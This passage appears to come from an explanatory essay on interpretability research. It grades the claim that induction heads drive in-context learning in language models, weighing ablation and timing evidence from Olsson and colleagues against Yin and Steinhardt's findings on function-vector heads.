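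Lan and colleagues say they are arguing for a system of review rather than particular rules, with a public platform that keeps criticisms, failed replications and corrections attached to the claims they concern. Their opening example, the dispute over group multiplication, supports the platform well but gives little support to checklists, because Chughtai's matrix account would have satisfied a guideline requiring interventions. Only a search for one specific step produced evidence against it.

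Joshi and colleagues mainly want authors to word their conclusions differently. They cite Bricken's paper among those that describe correlations in causal language, although Bricken's team also changed features and observed the output. The ladder is therefore better for grading single sentences than whole papers.

### Grading one claim: induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred, with the help of a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later reaches "Ada" again:

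1. At "Byron", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a position with a matching record and attends to "Byron".
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "Byron".

The second step uses the first step's output, so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers. Elhage and colleagues had already found such heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, and that model's weights show both the matching and the copying.

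Olsson's team measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed, but one-layer models showed no such jump. When the team changed the architecture so that each position automatically received information about the previous token, one-layer models could form induction heads and also showed the jump. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* recounts that removing the induction heads from small models reduced in-context learning. Olsson's team called its evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models and correlational for larger ones. For the larger models, it also gave examples of heads that copy text and seem to match phrases with their translations.

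Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* calls the explanation of induction heads arguably the strongest mechanistic claim in the field and rates it "triangulated", meaning that several independent kinds of evidence agree. But the rating applies only to the narrower claim that the heads copy from repeated sequences. The study acknowledges that nobody had formally tested how removing other heads affects tasks without repetition.

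Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt made a closely related comparison in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They tested tasks that a model has to work out from a few examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Earlier research had shown that adding such an output to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. In 12 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads are of both kinds, so Yin and Steinhardt also ablated each kind while leaving the overlapping heads intact. Ablating the induction heads then reduced accuracy much less.

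Other induction heads might have compensated for the missing ones, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. The same could have happened when Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads, but there the damage was large. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. If induction heads mainly help a model to learn function-vector heads, in-context learning would improve when induction heads form, even though function-vector heads later perform most of it. The timing Olsson's team observed is therefore compatible with both accounts.

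On the six-level scale, the claim that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning gets these grades:

| Models and measure | Deciding evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only models, loss later in a text | In-context learning falls sharply after ablation | 3 |
| Large models, loss later in a text | Attention patterns fit the label, and the timing matches (Olsson's evidence) | 1 |
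| Large models, tasks learned from examples | Ablating function-vector heads does more damage | Fails at 3 |

The small models miss level 4 because it also requires the heads to produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Mechanistic Validity credits the heads with doing this for copying, but in-context learning on ordinary text includes more than copying. The weights support the individual steps, which is the kind of evidence level 6 requires, but again only for copying. The failure in the last row applies to the claim that induction heads are the main cause. They may still contribute, and the models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.
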